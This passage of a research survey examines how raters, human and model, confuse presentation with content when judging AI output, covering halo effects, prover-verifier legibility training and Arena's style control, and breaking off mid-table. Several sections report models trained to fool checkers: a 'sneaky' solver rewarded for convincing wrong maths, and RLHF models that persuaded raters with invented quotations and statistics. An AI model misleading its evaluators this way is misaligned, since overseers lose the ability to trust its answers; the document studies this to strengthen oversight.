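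Later evaluations mostly kept the two scales and left out the comprehension questions. In 2007 Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues reported the results of their large annual comparison of translation systems in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*. Fluency and adequacy scores were so highly correlated that the organisers wondered whether the distinction was false. Annotators also agreed poorly with each other, with a kappa of about 0.25 for fluency and 0.23 for adequacy, against 0.37 when they ranked translations from best to worst. The next year the organisers replaced the two scales with rankings and similar comparisons, but a ranking again combines meaning and fluency in a single judgement.

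A halo effect may explain part of that correlation. But the systems of the time also tended to fail at fluency and adequacy together, since scrambled word order makes a sentence unpleasant to read and obscures who did what to whom. Later neural systems write smoothly even when they mistranslate. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) found that on unfamiliar subjects these systems could sacrifice adequacy entirely for fluency. So the 2007 correlation partly reflected the translations themselves, and it doesn't show how well annotators would separate meaning from fluency in a modern chatbot's output.

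Researchers then moved towards marking individual errors. In 2014, Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt set out a catalogue of error types called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. An annotator marks the faulty words, chooses an error type such as mistranslation, omission or grammar, and grades the severity. If a translation of the advice to the stranded driver left out the "don't" in "don't start the engine", the annotator would record a major accuracy error, while a missing comma would be a minor fluency error.

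Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) tested the method in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. Professional translators marked errors with the whole document in view. A major error usually counted as 5 points, a minor one as 1 point and a minor punctuation error as 0.1. Their ranking of systems differed substantially from the one crowd workers had produced with overall scores, and they clearly preferred human translations to machine output. The translators differed from the crowd workers in expertise as well as method, so these results can't be attributed to error marking alone.

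Error marking makes it harder for a halo effect to influence the score, because an annotator who dislikes a translation has to point to the words that are wrong. The total still combines accuracy and fluency, but anyone can use the marks to separate them. The method is harder to apply to chatbots. A translator can check accuracy against the original text, but the driver's question about petrol has no such text to check the answer against. Marking errors is also slow and expensive. In 2024 the organisers of the annual comparison adopted a cheaper version, in which annotators mark errors and grade their severity but no longer record their type.

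### Simpler German and better tutors

Text simplification is a useful test because it can easily improve a sentence's wording while damaging its meaning. In *DETECT*, Korobeynikova, Battisti and colleagues (2025) had six language models simplify 60 German sentences. Three native-speaking experts scored each of the 360 results from 0 to 100 for simplicity, fluency and how much of the original meaning it kept. Their scores for simplicity and meaning correlated at 0.25.

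The researchers also had three small open models score the sentences on the same criteria. The models' averaged scores for simplicity correlated at 0.82 with those for meaning and at 0.94 with those for fluency. The experts and the models scored the same sentences, so the true relationship between simplicity and meaning can't explain why the two correlated more strongly in the models' scores. More random error in the experts' scores could in principle explain it, but agreement on simplicity was hardly higher among the models than among the experts (0.41 against 0.37). Most likely, a general impression of each sentence strongly influenced the models' scores on all the criteria. Their simplicity scores correlated much more strongly with their own meaning scores than with the experts' simplicity scores (0.28).

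The experts look much better, but they may still have had some halo even with a correlation of 0.25. Simplifying a sentence often means cutting something out of it, and Korobeynikova and colleagues cite evidence that simplicity and meaning preservation tend to trade off. If the true correlation in these sentences were −0.5, a shared impression as strong as the one in the worked example would raise it to exactly 0.25. The models were also small (seven or eight billion parameters each), so we can infer little from this result about the much larger models that developers can now use as judges.

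Teachers have been less successful at keeping several qualities apart. Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, recruited 35 people who reported teaching experience to compare human tutors with an AI tutor on 210 maths word problems. For each problem, five of them read an excerpt from each tutor's conversation, without being told that any tutor was an AI, and chose the better tutor for engagement, empathy, conciseness and scaffolding, which means helping a student towards an answer without giving it away. Raters chose the AI tutor more often on all four, although its lead on engagement could be due to chance.

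Each rater's choices on the four measures agreed with one another more than different raters' choices on the same measure did. We would expect more agreement between raters on each measure if they had been responding only to four distinct features of the conversations. Each rater seems to have preferred one tutor overall and favoured that tutor on several questions, as we would expect from a halo effect. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping definitions of the measures could have had a similar effect.

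Raters found the AI tutor more concise, even though its full conversations had more turns in 135 of the 210 pairs and fewer in only 68. This mismatch is probably not a halo effect, because raters saw only the first five turns of each conversation and couldn't tell which ran longer. Their instructions also defined conciseness as making progress with the problem. When a rating seems to contradict an objective measure, it helps to check whether raters were asked about the same thing.

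None of the four measures assessed correctness. The researchers chose an AI tutor with safeguards against mathematical mistakes because they thought there was no point in comparing how a tutor taught if its maths might be wrong. The study therefore shows that raters struggled to separate several aspects of good teaching, but not whether they could have separated any of them from mathematical accuracy.

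### Halo in essay scores

In August 2026 Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, an independent researcher, released *LLM Judges as Raters*, a much larger test in which 12 model judges scored 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and the other 1,400 were in English. Markers score ENEM essays on five competencies, which range from command of formal Portuguese to the quality of the argument, so the rubric covers both writing and content.

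The model judges' raw scores on the five competencies correlated at 0.48 to 0.79 on average. Sunkavalli doesn't count this as evidence of a halo, because students who argue well often write well too. He fitted a statistical model that predicts each score from the overall quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency, then subtracted the predictions from the actual scores. Suppose the statistical model predicts that a judge will give an essay 120 out of 200 for both grammar and argument, and the judge gives 160 for both. Each score is 40 points above the prediction. If a judge's differences from the predictions usually go in the same direction across competencies, the judge probably has a general impression of each essay that the statistical model doesn't account for. Sunkavalli's measure of halo is the average correlation between these differences.

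This measure picks up impressions that differ from one judge to another but largely misses a bias they all share. If every judge overrates the argument of a well-written essay, the statistical model will attribute the inflated scores to the essay's quality, and the measure won't detect the bias. Shared bias may matter more for chatbot answers, since developers often pool the votes of many raters who may all like the same polished style.

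Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli planned to compare the model judges with trained human markers. The models' average halo on the ENEM essays was 0.26. The human markers' combined average was 0.15, on two sets of English essays that they had scored for separate traits. The difference just exceeded the margin of 0.10 he had set in advance, which suggested that the models had a stronger halo than people. But the two groups had scored different essays in different languages with different rubrics, so he had 11 of the models score the traits on the same English essays as the humans, and analysed all the scores together.

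| English essays | Halo of model judges | Halo of the two human markers |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second set | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

When Sunkavalli analysed the humans together with the models, the humans seemed to have more of a halo. Their values rose from between 0 and 0.26 when analysed alone to between 0.36 and 0.59, although their scores hadn't changed. One likely reason is that the 11 models outnumber the two humans, so the estimate of each essay's quality leans towards the models' scores. When a human marker disagrees with that estimate on every criterion, the disagreement counts as a halo. Sunkavalli calls the question unresolved. He also admits that he ran the second comparison only after he knew the result of the first, and might not have run it if the first result had been the opposite.

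He also tested a remedy. Six of the cheaper models scored 125 essays again, with a separate request for each competency, so a model could not see its grammar score when it scored the argument. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six models. This agrees with Wu and Aji's observation that GPT-4 judged accuracy differently when they asked only about accuracy.

Halving the halo doesn't necessarily mean that the separate scores were more accurate. A model judge's scores vary a little at random from one request to the next, so separate requests can give each score its own random error. As the formula above shows, random error lowers a correlation even when the shared impression is as strong as before. Comparing the separate scores with careful human scores for each competency would show whether they were more accurate. The test was also small, and Sunkavalli added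 it after the planned part of the study.

### Longer answers and more references

A grader's written reasons can show whether a score reflects the writing or the content. "I had to read this three times" is a complaint about presentation, while "the dose is wrong" is a complaint about content. But reasons can also mislead. Hosking and colleagues' raters reported extra factual errors in answers whose real fault was that they had been written for a different question.

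*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) examined how three evaluators explained their ratings of answers from four chatbots. In the first of three rounds, the evaluators scored each answer from 1 to 5 on a long list of criteria and explained each score. Their explanations often concerned a different criterion from the one they were scoring. For example, explanations of correctness scores were sometimes about depth, bias or consistency. Someone who saw only a low correctness score would look for a false claim, when the evaluator may just have wanted more detail.

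The evaluators tended to treat long, dense answers as good ones and to trust answers with many references, whether or not the references were relevant. When one question asked which public health problem had marred the 2024 Olympics, an evaluator complained that the chatbot had named only one. In the second round, three evaluators gave different relevance scores to an answer about travelling to a meeting by train. Two of them agreed about what was wrong with the content but disagreed about how much it mattered. One gave the lowest score because there was no actual timetable, while the other gave a middling score and complained that the timetable and travel costs were both missing. The third gave the highest score without explaining why.

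References can count as either content or presentation. A source that supports a claim adds content, while a dead link only makes the answer look well researched. An evaluator who praises the number of references without opening them is judging presentation, even if she records the score under "credibility".

The evidence is thin. All three evaluators belonged to the research team, and two colleagues decided when an explanation didn't match its criterion. Oliveira and colleagues give examples but don't count how often each confusion occurred. They also report that some positive scores came with negative comments, so an evaluator's stated reason didn't always explain the score.

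### Why professionals preferred human work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had professional graders explain their choices in writing on a larger scale. It compared AI models with human professionals on 220 tasks, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck, from 44 occupations. Graders from the same occupation compared the finished work without being told who or what had made it. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

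The researchers sorted the justifications by the main reason for each loss. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lost most often because they had not followed instructions. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and it and Grok 4 made the fewest accuracy errors. A developer who saw only GPT-5's win rate might have tried to improve its knowledge when formatting was the more urgent problem.

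These reasons separate some kinds of poor work from poor presentation, but only roughly. Each loss got at most one label, so a report with both a wrong total and an ugly layout could count under only one. "Failed to follow instructions" covers both kinds of fault, since Gemini and Grok sometimes ignored the data they were given and sometimes delivered the wrong file format. Formatting problems don't always make work unclear, either. A clumsy font leaves the content intact, but text that runs off the edge of a slide can't be read, and the labels don't distinguish between these cases.

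To fix formatting problems, Patwardhan and colleagues also told GPT-5 to convert its documents into images, inspect them and correct any faults. The stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs disappeared. The share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. This suggests that poor presentation had kept it from winning some comparisons, but the same prompt also told GPT-5 to check its work for correctness and cut needless words, so we can't attribute the whole gain to formatting.

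Other experts then judged how serious GPT-5's losses were and rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. In another 23% or so, they disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's version. In the rest, just under half, GPT-5's work was usable but the human's was better. The published breakdown doesn't combine the two sets of labels, so we can't tell whether the formatting losses were mostly the usable ones.

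### Why two AI-written papers were rejected

The most detailed reasons come from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which covers only two pieces of work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the main research questions from two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it was built for. The agents had six days to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then reviewed the results, scoring quality and clarity separately.

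| Agent's paper | Quality (out of 4) | Clarity (out of 4) | Overall (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar data | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The clearer paper got the lower quality score, which we would not expect if a single impression had determined both scores. But there were only two papers, each with different reviewers, so the result could easily be due to some reviewers marking clarity or quality more harshly than others.

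The written reviews are more informative. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second paper, objected that the agent had made "a huge leap" by trying a few signals from inside the model, finding that they didn't work and concluding that no such signal could. Rewriting the paper would not make that conclusion follow from those experiments, so this is a content failure. He also wrote that it was "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important", a problem that an editor might have been able to fix.

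David Africa's review of the personas paper is harder to separate into criticisms of content and criticisms of writing. He called the experiments bizarre and hard to understand, and said the dense, heavily hedged prose often obscured what the agent had done and found. A reviewer who can't tell what was done has to base his quality score partly on guesswork, and may mistake a badly described experiment for a bad one.

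Kirgis and colleagues had other evidence about the research itself. The logs showed that the agents had abandoned promising ideas after small, underpowered tests, and AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. So these papers had serious faults of content as well as poor writing. However, the human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way.

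The agents had also rewritten their papers before the reviewers saw them, because the organisers found the original versions inscrutable and told the agents to make them more accessible. Nobody scored the original versions, so we can't tell how much the rewrite helped or whether it changed the reviewers' opinion of the research.

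## Judging whether an answer is right under time limits

The reviewers of those two AI-written papers had no answer key, so nobody could check whether their verdicts were right. Researchers can check verdicts on questions with known answers. If they know that a sum comes to 260 or that a program fails half its tests, they can count how often raters get the verdict wrong and see whether raters do worse when an answer is harder to follow.

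### False acceptance and false rejection

A *false acceptance* is a wrong answer that a rater judges right, and a *false rejection* is a right answer that a rater judges wrong. If the driver with petrol in her diesel car believed the readable but bad advice, topped up the tank and drove home, that would be a false acceptance. If she dismissed the good advice as nonsense because it was full of jargon, that would be a false rejection.

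Suppose two raters each check the same 100 answers, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong. (The counts are invented.)

| | Rater A accepts | Rater A rejects | Rater B accepts | Rater B rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 right answers | 48 | 12 | 36 | 24 |
| 40 wrong answers | 14 | 26 | 2 | 38 |

Raters A and B each misjudge 26 of 100 answers, but they make different mistakes. Rater A accepts 35% of the wrong answers and rejects 20% of the right ones, while Rater B accepts 5% of the wrong answers and rejects 40% of the right ones. A study that reported only that both raters were right 74% of the time would not show this difference. Training on A's verdicts would reward more wrong answers, while training on B's would penalise more right ones.

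A false acceptance can happen because a wrong answer is well written, and a false rejection because a right answer is badly written, but both errors have other causes too. A rater who clicks at random makes both, and one who doesn't know the subject may make either, however the answer is worded. A rater who accepts everything makes only false acceptances. To attribute errors to presentation, a researcher needs comparable raters to judge clear and unclear answers, with the same proportion of right answers in each set.

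### A solver trained only to be correct

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI came fairly close to this design in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They used primary-school maths problems to study *legibility*, or how easily a reader can follow an answer and check whether it is right.

Researchers started with a large model from the GPT-4 family that had been trained only lightly on human-written maths. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for correct final answers and not for readable working. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways within one answer. Late in training the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the final answers were still right.

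To test whether people could still check the solutions, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each one right or wrong. The contractors could not use a calculator, scratch paper or the internet, and had to guess if they ran out of time. Each contractor saw a balance of right and wrong solutions from each version of the solver, so accepting every solution would not have helped. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

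In a sample task, a pink frog, a blue beetle and a green toad each weigh 50 pounds. The frog weighs 10 pounds less than a yellow snake and 20 pounds more than a red bird. The contractor has to check the total weight of all five animals and their 20-pound container. The solution reaches the correct answer, 260 pounds, but it claims that "the pink frog is a green toad" and adds up the weights in a long chain of half-finished sums.

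The contractors judged the trained solver's solutions less accurately and more slowly than those of the original model. OpenAI's own summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports nearly twice as many errors. The contractors' instructions were to be lenient about language and concentrate on the maths, so they were probably not marking solutions down for style. More likely, they could not follow the working in time, which would be a communication failure.

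Kirchner and colleagues report one accuracy figure for right and wrong solutions together, so we can't tell which mistake became more common, accepting wrong solutions or rejecting right ones. Contractors who ran out of time and guessed would have made both. Some of the recorded mistakes may also have been reasonable verdicts, because the answer key was based only on the final number, whereas the contractors had to evaluate the whole solution. A contractor who rejected incoherent working that happened to end in the right number would have been marked wrong.

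Some of the extra errors may have another explanation. A more accurate solver may make fewer obvious mistakes, so its wrong solutions may be harder to catch even when they are clearly written. The contractors' accuracy fell most on problems that the solver could not reliably solve. The researchers could have tested this explanation by having an editor rewrite the same solutions clearly without correcting them, but they trained a new solver instead.

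### Training a solver to be checkable

Kirchner and colleagues used a second, much smaller model to check the solver's solutions. In the main experiment, the checker's initial training used about a thousandth of the computing power that went into the solver. They reasoned that a solution simple enough for a weak model to check might also be easier for a hurried person to check.

In each round, the researchers first trained the checker to score right solutions higher than wrong solutions to the same problem, using the Bradley–Terry loss used for reward models. They then trained the solver in two roles, a helpful one that earned rewards for right solutions that convinced the checker and a sneaky one that earned them for convincing wrong solutions. Both models restarted from their original state in the next round, but the checker's training examples now included solutions from earlier rounds,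 so tricks that had fooled it before were less likely to work.

Kirchner and colleagues had a two-part goal, completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful solver produces correct solutions and the checker accepts them. Soundness means the checker rejects every wrong solution, even from a solver trying to deceive it. Perfect soundness would eliminate false acceptances, and perfect completeness would eliminate false rejections of the helpful solver's work, but in practice the researchers aimed only to reduce both.

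The reward itself depended on the checker's opinion as well as on the right answer. Let $V'$ be the checker's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. In the helpful role, the reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution is right,}\\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution is wrong,}\\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0. \end{cases}$$

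A right solution that scored 0.5 above average earned 0.5, and a wrong one that scored 0.2 above average lost 0.2. But a right solution that scored below average lost a full point. A right answer that failed to convince the checker therefore lost more than a mildly convincing wrong one. In the sneaky role, the first solution would lose 0.5 and the second would earn 0.2.

The researchers also tried a rule that put correctness first, but training went less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solvers quickly adopted different styles, which let the checker tell them apart without learning to check the maths.

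Under the first rule, training made the helpful solver's solutions easier for people to check, and the contractors judged them more accurately and quickly in later rounds. By the end, the contractors did as well as they had with the original model's solutions, even though the helpful solver got substantially more problems right.

The solver trained to write checkable solutions got fewer answers right than the solver trained only to be correct. OpenAI says the checkable solver achieved about half of the improvement in accuracy. For example, if training for correctness alone had raised accuracy from 60% to 80%, training for checkability would have raised it to about 70%. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the *legibility tax*. A rater who could check every solution perfectly would prefer the solver trained only to be correct, but a rater with 45 seconds might judge the checkable solver's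 answers more reliably.

Because the sneaky solver was meant to produce wrong solutions, its results provide some evidence about false acceptance alone. The contractors caught fewer of its mistakes as the rounds went on. In an early round, a sneaky solution to a question about leftover lemonade included speculation about the seller's relatives. A later one, about the cost of paint, sounded sensible throughout but had a single wrong step. However, this was a pilot with only 10 contractors, who had one minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

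The tax may arise partly because the solver's written working had to both find the answer and persuade the checker. Kirchner and colleagues suggested training one model to solve the problem and another to explain the solution. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) develops this idea with a "translator" that turns a fixed solver's solutions into a checkable form. The solver can then be trained for accuracy alone, although the translator can introduce errors.

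It is uncertain whether any of this works for other tasks, because Kirchner and colleagues used one set of fairly easy problems, each with a single correct number as its answer. They also found that a checker with a ten-thousandth of the solver's computing power made training unstable, while one as large as the solver led to solutions that were accurate but hard to follow.

### Convincing mistakes after RLHF

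The sneaky solver was deceptive because the researchers rewarded it for deception. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* whether RLHF could make wrong answers more convincing when nobody intended it to.

The study used two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The 35 raters had the passage and three minutes to decide which option was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, so most people could have read only about a fifth of one in that time. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether the program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

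Wen and colleagues compared each model before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. They trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model built from judgments of similar arguments and once with a general one built from public votes on chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which is roughly how their raters checked programs.

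| Task | Change in answers accepted | Mistaken verdicts | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

After training, false acceptance rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming, though the abstract writes these increases as percentages. Each rate rose by about 60% in relative terms, while the models' answers were hardly more correct than before. Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance only on questions that both versions got wrong, so the increase does not come from the trained model failing on different questions.

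Before RLHF, raters on the reading task were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. After RLHF with the task-specific reward model, they were wrong 58.5% of the time. If the arguments had only been too hard to follow, we would expect the raters to do about as well as chance. Their higher error rate suggests that the arguments misled them.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the change. Raters earned more for correct verdicts, and the reading raters used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF. The programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Most raters also made more mistakes after RLHF, including nine of the ten programmers.

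In the reading task, the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. One response argued that open-access publishing would increase publishers' funds, using made-up quotations full of economic statistics. A rater explained that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The quotations and figures would have been good reasons to accept the answer if they had been real, so the rater was responding to false content and not merely to fluent prose.

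Unclear presentation can also cause false acceptance, when a rater who can't follow an answer falls back on a weaker check. In the programming results, Wen and colleagues found that the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic than the original model's. One of the original model's programs was wrong but clearly organised, which made the mistake easy to find. The trained model's program for the same problem was harder to read and passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original's. The raters gave up on following its logic and wrote their own tests, all of which it passed.

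### Problems with the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) doubt that the training was realistic. They planned to build on the experiment but found what they consider major bugs in its code.

During training on the reading task, the software cut each passage to a small fraction of its length before passing it to the model. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and estimated that about 86–88% of the shortened ones contained too little information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, with none of the passage. Because the model usually could not work out the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, the model could do little to raise its reward except argue more persuasively. When Chandna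 and colleagues repeated the training with the original setup, their models ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time.

The programming task had similar problems. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have led the model to write dense code, which could help explain why the programs became harder to read. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the programming experiment to test this.

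They did rerun the reading task with the general reward model. With roughly the original setup, the reward again rose while accuracy slipped. They then gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, had the model reason before answering, and changed the reward model's prompt. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

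This suggests that the setup mattered a great deal, but it doesn't show which part. Chandna and colleagues attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing information. Yet when they cut the passages again while keeping the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing passages alone were therefore not enough to reproduce the original pattern with a different model and prompts.

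Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead people. They think the risk is plausible, particularly for future models, but that these experiments provide little evidence of how often models mislead people under standard training. They did not repeat the tests with human raters or retrain the reading model with the task-specific reward model.

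Wen's team replied that they limited the information deliberately, because a real rater cannot check a long article in a few minutes either. They also said that common training software cuts inputs short, and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may face the same problem. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these choices. Hiding the passage from a reward model may fairly imitate a rater with no time to read it, but hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer the question is harder to defend.

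The dispute matters less for what raters can detect than for what RLHF usually does. Raters accepted more of the trained model's wrong answers, whatever made those answers persuasive. This shows that people given a few minutes can mistake invented evidence for good content. But the 24.1- and 18.3-point increases should not be used to estimate how much a properly run RLHF process would mislead people.

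### How often raters turned down right answers

Wen and colleagues' main results concern false acceptance, but their other figures also allow a rough estimate of false rejection. If we know how many answers were right, how many a rater accepted and how many verdicts were mistaken, then

$$\text{false rejections} = \frac{\text{right answers} + \text{mistaken verdicts} - \text{accepted answers}}{2}.$$

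For Rater A in the table of invented counts, this gives $(60 + 26 - 62)/2 = 12$, which matches the table. The formula works because adding the right answers to the mistaken verdicts counts each false rejection twice, and subtracting the accepted answers removes everything else.

We can apply it to the changes after RLHF if we assume that the share of right answers stayed the same, which is close to what Wen and colleagues report. In the reading task with the task-specific reward model, mistaken verdicts rose by 15.6 points and acceptances by 6.0, so false rejections rose by about 5 per 100 answers. With the general reward model they fell by about 1 per 100, and in programming they hardly changed. Each point of change in the share of right answers would alter these estimates by half a point, so only the first estimate is large enough to take seriously.

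False rejections did not rise in programming, even though the trained model's code had become harder to read. If raters had rejected whatever they couldn't follow, they should have turned down more correct programs too. Wen and colleagues measured readability on incorrect programs, though, so the correct ones may have stayed clearer. Raters could also run a correct program, see it pass their tests and accept it without understanding how it worked, whereas readers of medical or legal advice have no equivalent test.

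Another experiment by Wen and colleagues comes closer to testing good content that is poorly presented. They trained the models on true correctness, so the reading model earned a reward only for choosing the right option, not for the quality of its argument. They then tested raters on 160 of the questions. The models gave more right answers than before, but raters accepted only slightly more answers, or even fewer. In the reading task, the arguments were generally unconvincing and led raters to say they were unsure.

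Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as a rejection, so some false rejections may have come from raters who were unsure about a correct answer because they found no good reason in the argument to believe it. The missing reasons might be a fault of content if the question required a justification, but the chosen answer was correct, and a better explanation might have been enough to get it accepted.

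### Students judging circuit solutions

More recent models can still persuade people to accept wrong answers. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, had 24 undergraduates compare solutions from versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini to ten problems on digital circuits. The students, who were all taking or had recently finished a course on the subject, chose which two models to compare and could see which model had written each solution.

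In the first problem, the models had to work out the sequence of numbers a particular counter circuit would step through. The official answer was 0, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4 and then 0 again. GPT and Claude treated the circuit as a standard counter that runs from 0 to 7, and Gemini's answer ran from 0 to 5. According to the study's answer key, all three models got each of the first seven problems wrong. But in 68% of their judgments on those problems, students identified a wrong solution as correct.

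The format of the question probably raised that figure. Students chose whether the first model, the second, both or neither was correct. Both solutions were always wrong on these problems, so "neither" was the only right choice, and a student guessing at random would have been wrong 75% of the time. The students did only slightly better. Being asked which model was correct may also have led them to assume that at least one was.

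Strict marking may have raised the false acceptance rate further. On two of the seven problems, the models designed circuits that did the required job but broke the wiring rules, and these were marked wrong. A student who accepted such a design recognised that it would work but missed or ignored a rule. Even if students accepted every solution to those two problems, the false acceptance rate on the other five would still be about 55%, assuming each problem received the same number of judgments.

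Thota and colleagues think the students trusted the solutions because the explanations were fluent and confident. This is plausible because a confident tone hid factual errors from Hosking and colleagues' raters. But the students never saw the same wrong solutions in hesitant or clumsy prose, so the study can't separate the effect of presentation from the effects of the models' reputations or the students' difficulty with the subject. The study also doesn't report a time limit. If there was none, more time alone would not have solved the problem.

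Thota and colleagues could have used the last three problems to measure how often the same students rejected a correct solution, because Gemini solved all three and the other two models solved two. They say that students rated the solutions to the final two problems highly, but they do not report a false rejection rate.

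## Public votes on chatbot answers

Arena, earlier called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is the best-known public site for comparing chatbots. A research organisation called LMSYS ran it in its first years. Voters don't know which models they are judging, unlike the students who judged the circuit solutions, and there is usually no answer key like the one the researchers had in that study. Developers care about Arena's rankings, so it matters whether a model climbs because its answers are better or because they look better.

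### What a voter sees

A visitor types a question and gets two answers side by side, labelled Model A and Model B. She can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. As Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) point out in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, this prevents her from favouring a model for its reputation.

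Arena has added two other ways to vote. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains that a voter can now ask a follow-up question after the models' names appear. Two newly drawn models reply, and both are given the answer that won the previous round. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site has also turned 10% of ordinary single-model chats into blind comparisons since March 2026.

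LMArena has released 140,000 votes from April to July 2025. Each record holds the conversation, the names of the two models, the verdict, labels for the type of question, and counts of tokens (words or pieces of words) and formatting, but not the voter's reason. If the driver with petrol in her diesel car had asked Arena for help, she might have seen sound advice full of jargon (answer A) next to readable but bad advice to top up the tank and drive home (answer B). A vote for B would show that she preferred it, but not whether she had weighed A's advice and rejected it or had stopped reading A because she didn't understand the jargon.

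### Adjusting scores for style

In August 2024 LMSYS introduced a correction that it called style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes the problem with two imaginary models, one accurate but terse and the other weaker on substance but long and attractively formatted. Style control adds four terms to the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma_1 z_1+\gamma_2 z_2+\gamma_3 z_3+\gamma_4 z_4)}}.$$

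Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models. Each $z$ measures how much the two answers differ in one feature (length in tokens, or the number of headers, bold passages or lists), and each $\gamma$ is that feature's weight. A logistic regression finds the strengths and weights that together best predict the votes.

LMSYS scales each difference in two steps. It first divides the difference by the sum, so that for length it computes

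$$\frac{\text{length}_A-\text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A+\text{length}_B}.$$

LMSYS divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so an extra 20 tokens counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (about 0.02). It then standardises every feature so that 1 means one standard deviation, which makes the weights comparable.

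Suppose a model called Ornate beats a model called Plain in 64% of votes. On Arena's scale, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds, that is a lead of 100 points. If we fix Plain at 1000, Ornate scores 1100. Now suppose that their answers always differ as in the table below, that the standard deviation of every proportional difference is 0.5, and that votes on other pairs of answers have already supplied the weights. (All the numbers are invented.)

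| Feature | Ornate | Plain | Proportional difference | Standardised ($z$) | Weight ($\gamma$) | $\gamma z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 300 | 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Headers | 4 | 0 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Bold passages | 9 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Lists | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A 64% win rate corresponds to log-odds of about 0.575. The style terms account for 0.45 of that, which leaves 0.125 for the difference in strength, or about 22 points. Ornate's score falls from 1100 to 1022. If both models wrote in the same style, the formula predicts Ornate would win only 53% of the time.

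Ornate's answers are always longer and more formatted by the same amount, so votes on these two models alone could not separate its style from its strength. This is the problem with perfectly correlated features that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar described. The weights therefore have to come from other votes.

### Published weights and changes in rank

LMSYS fitted the formula with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone.

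| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
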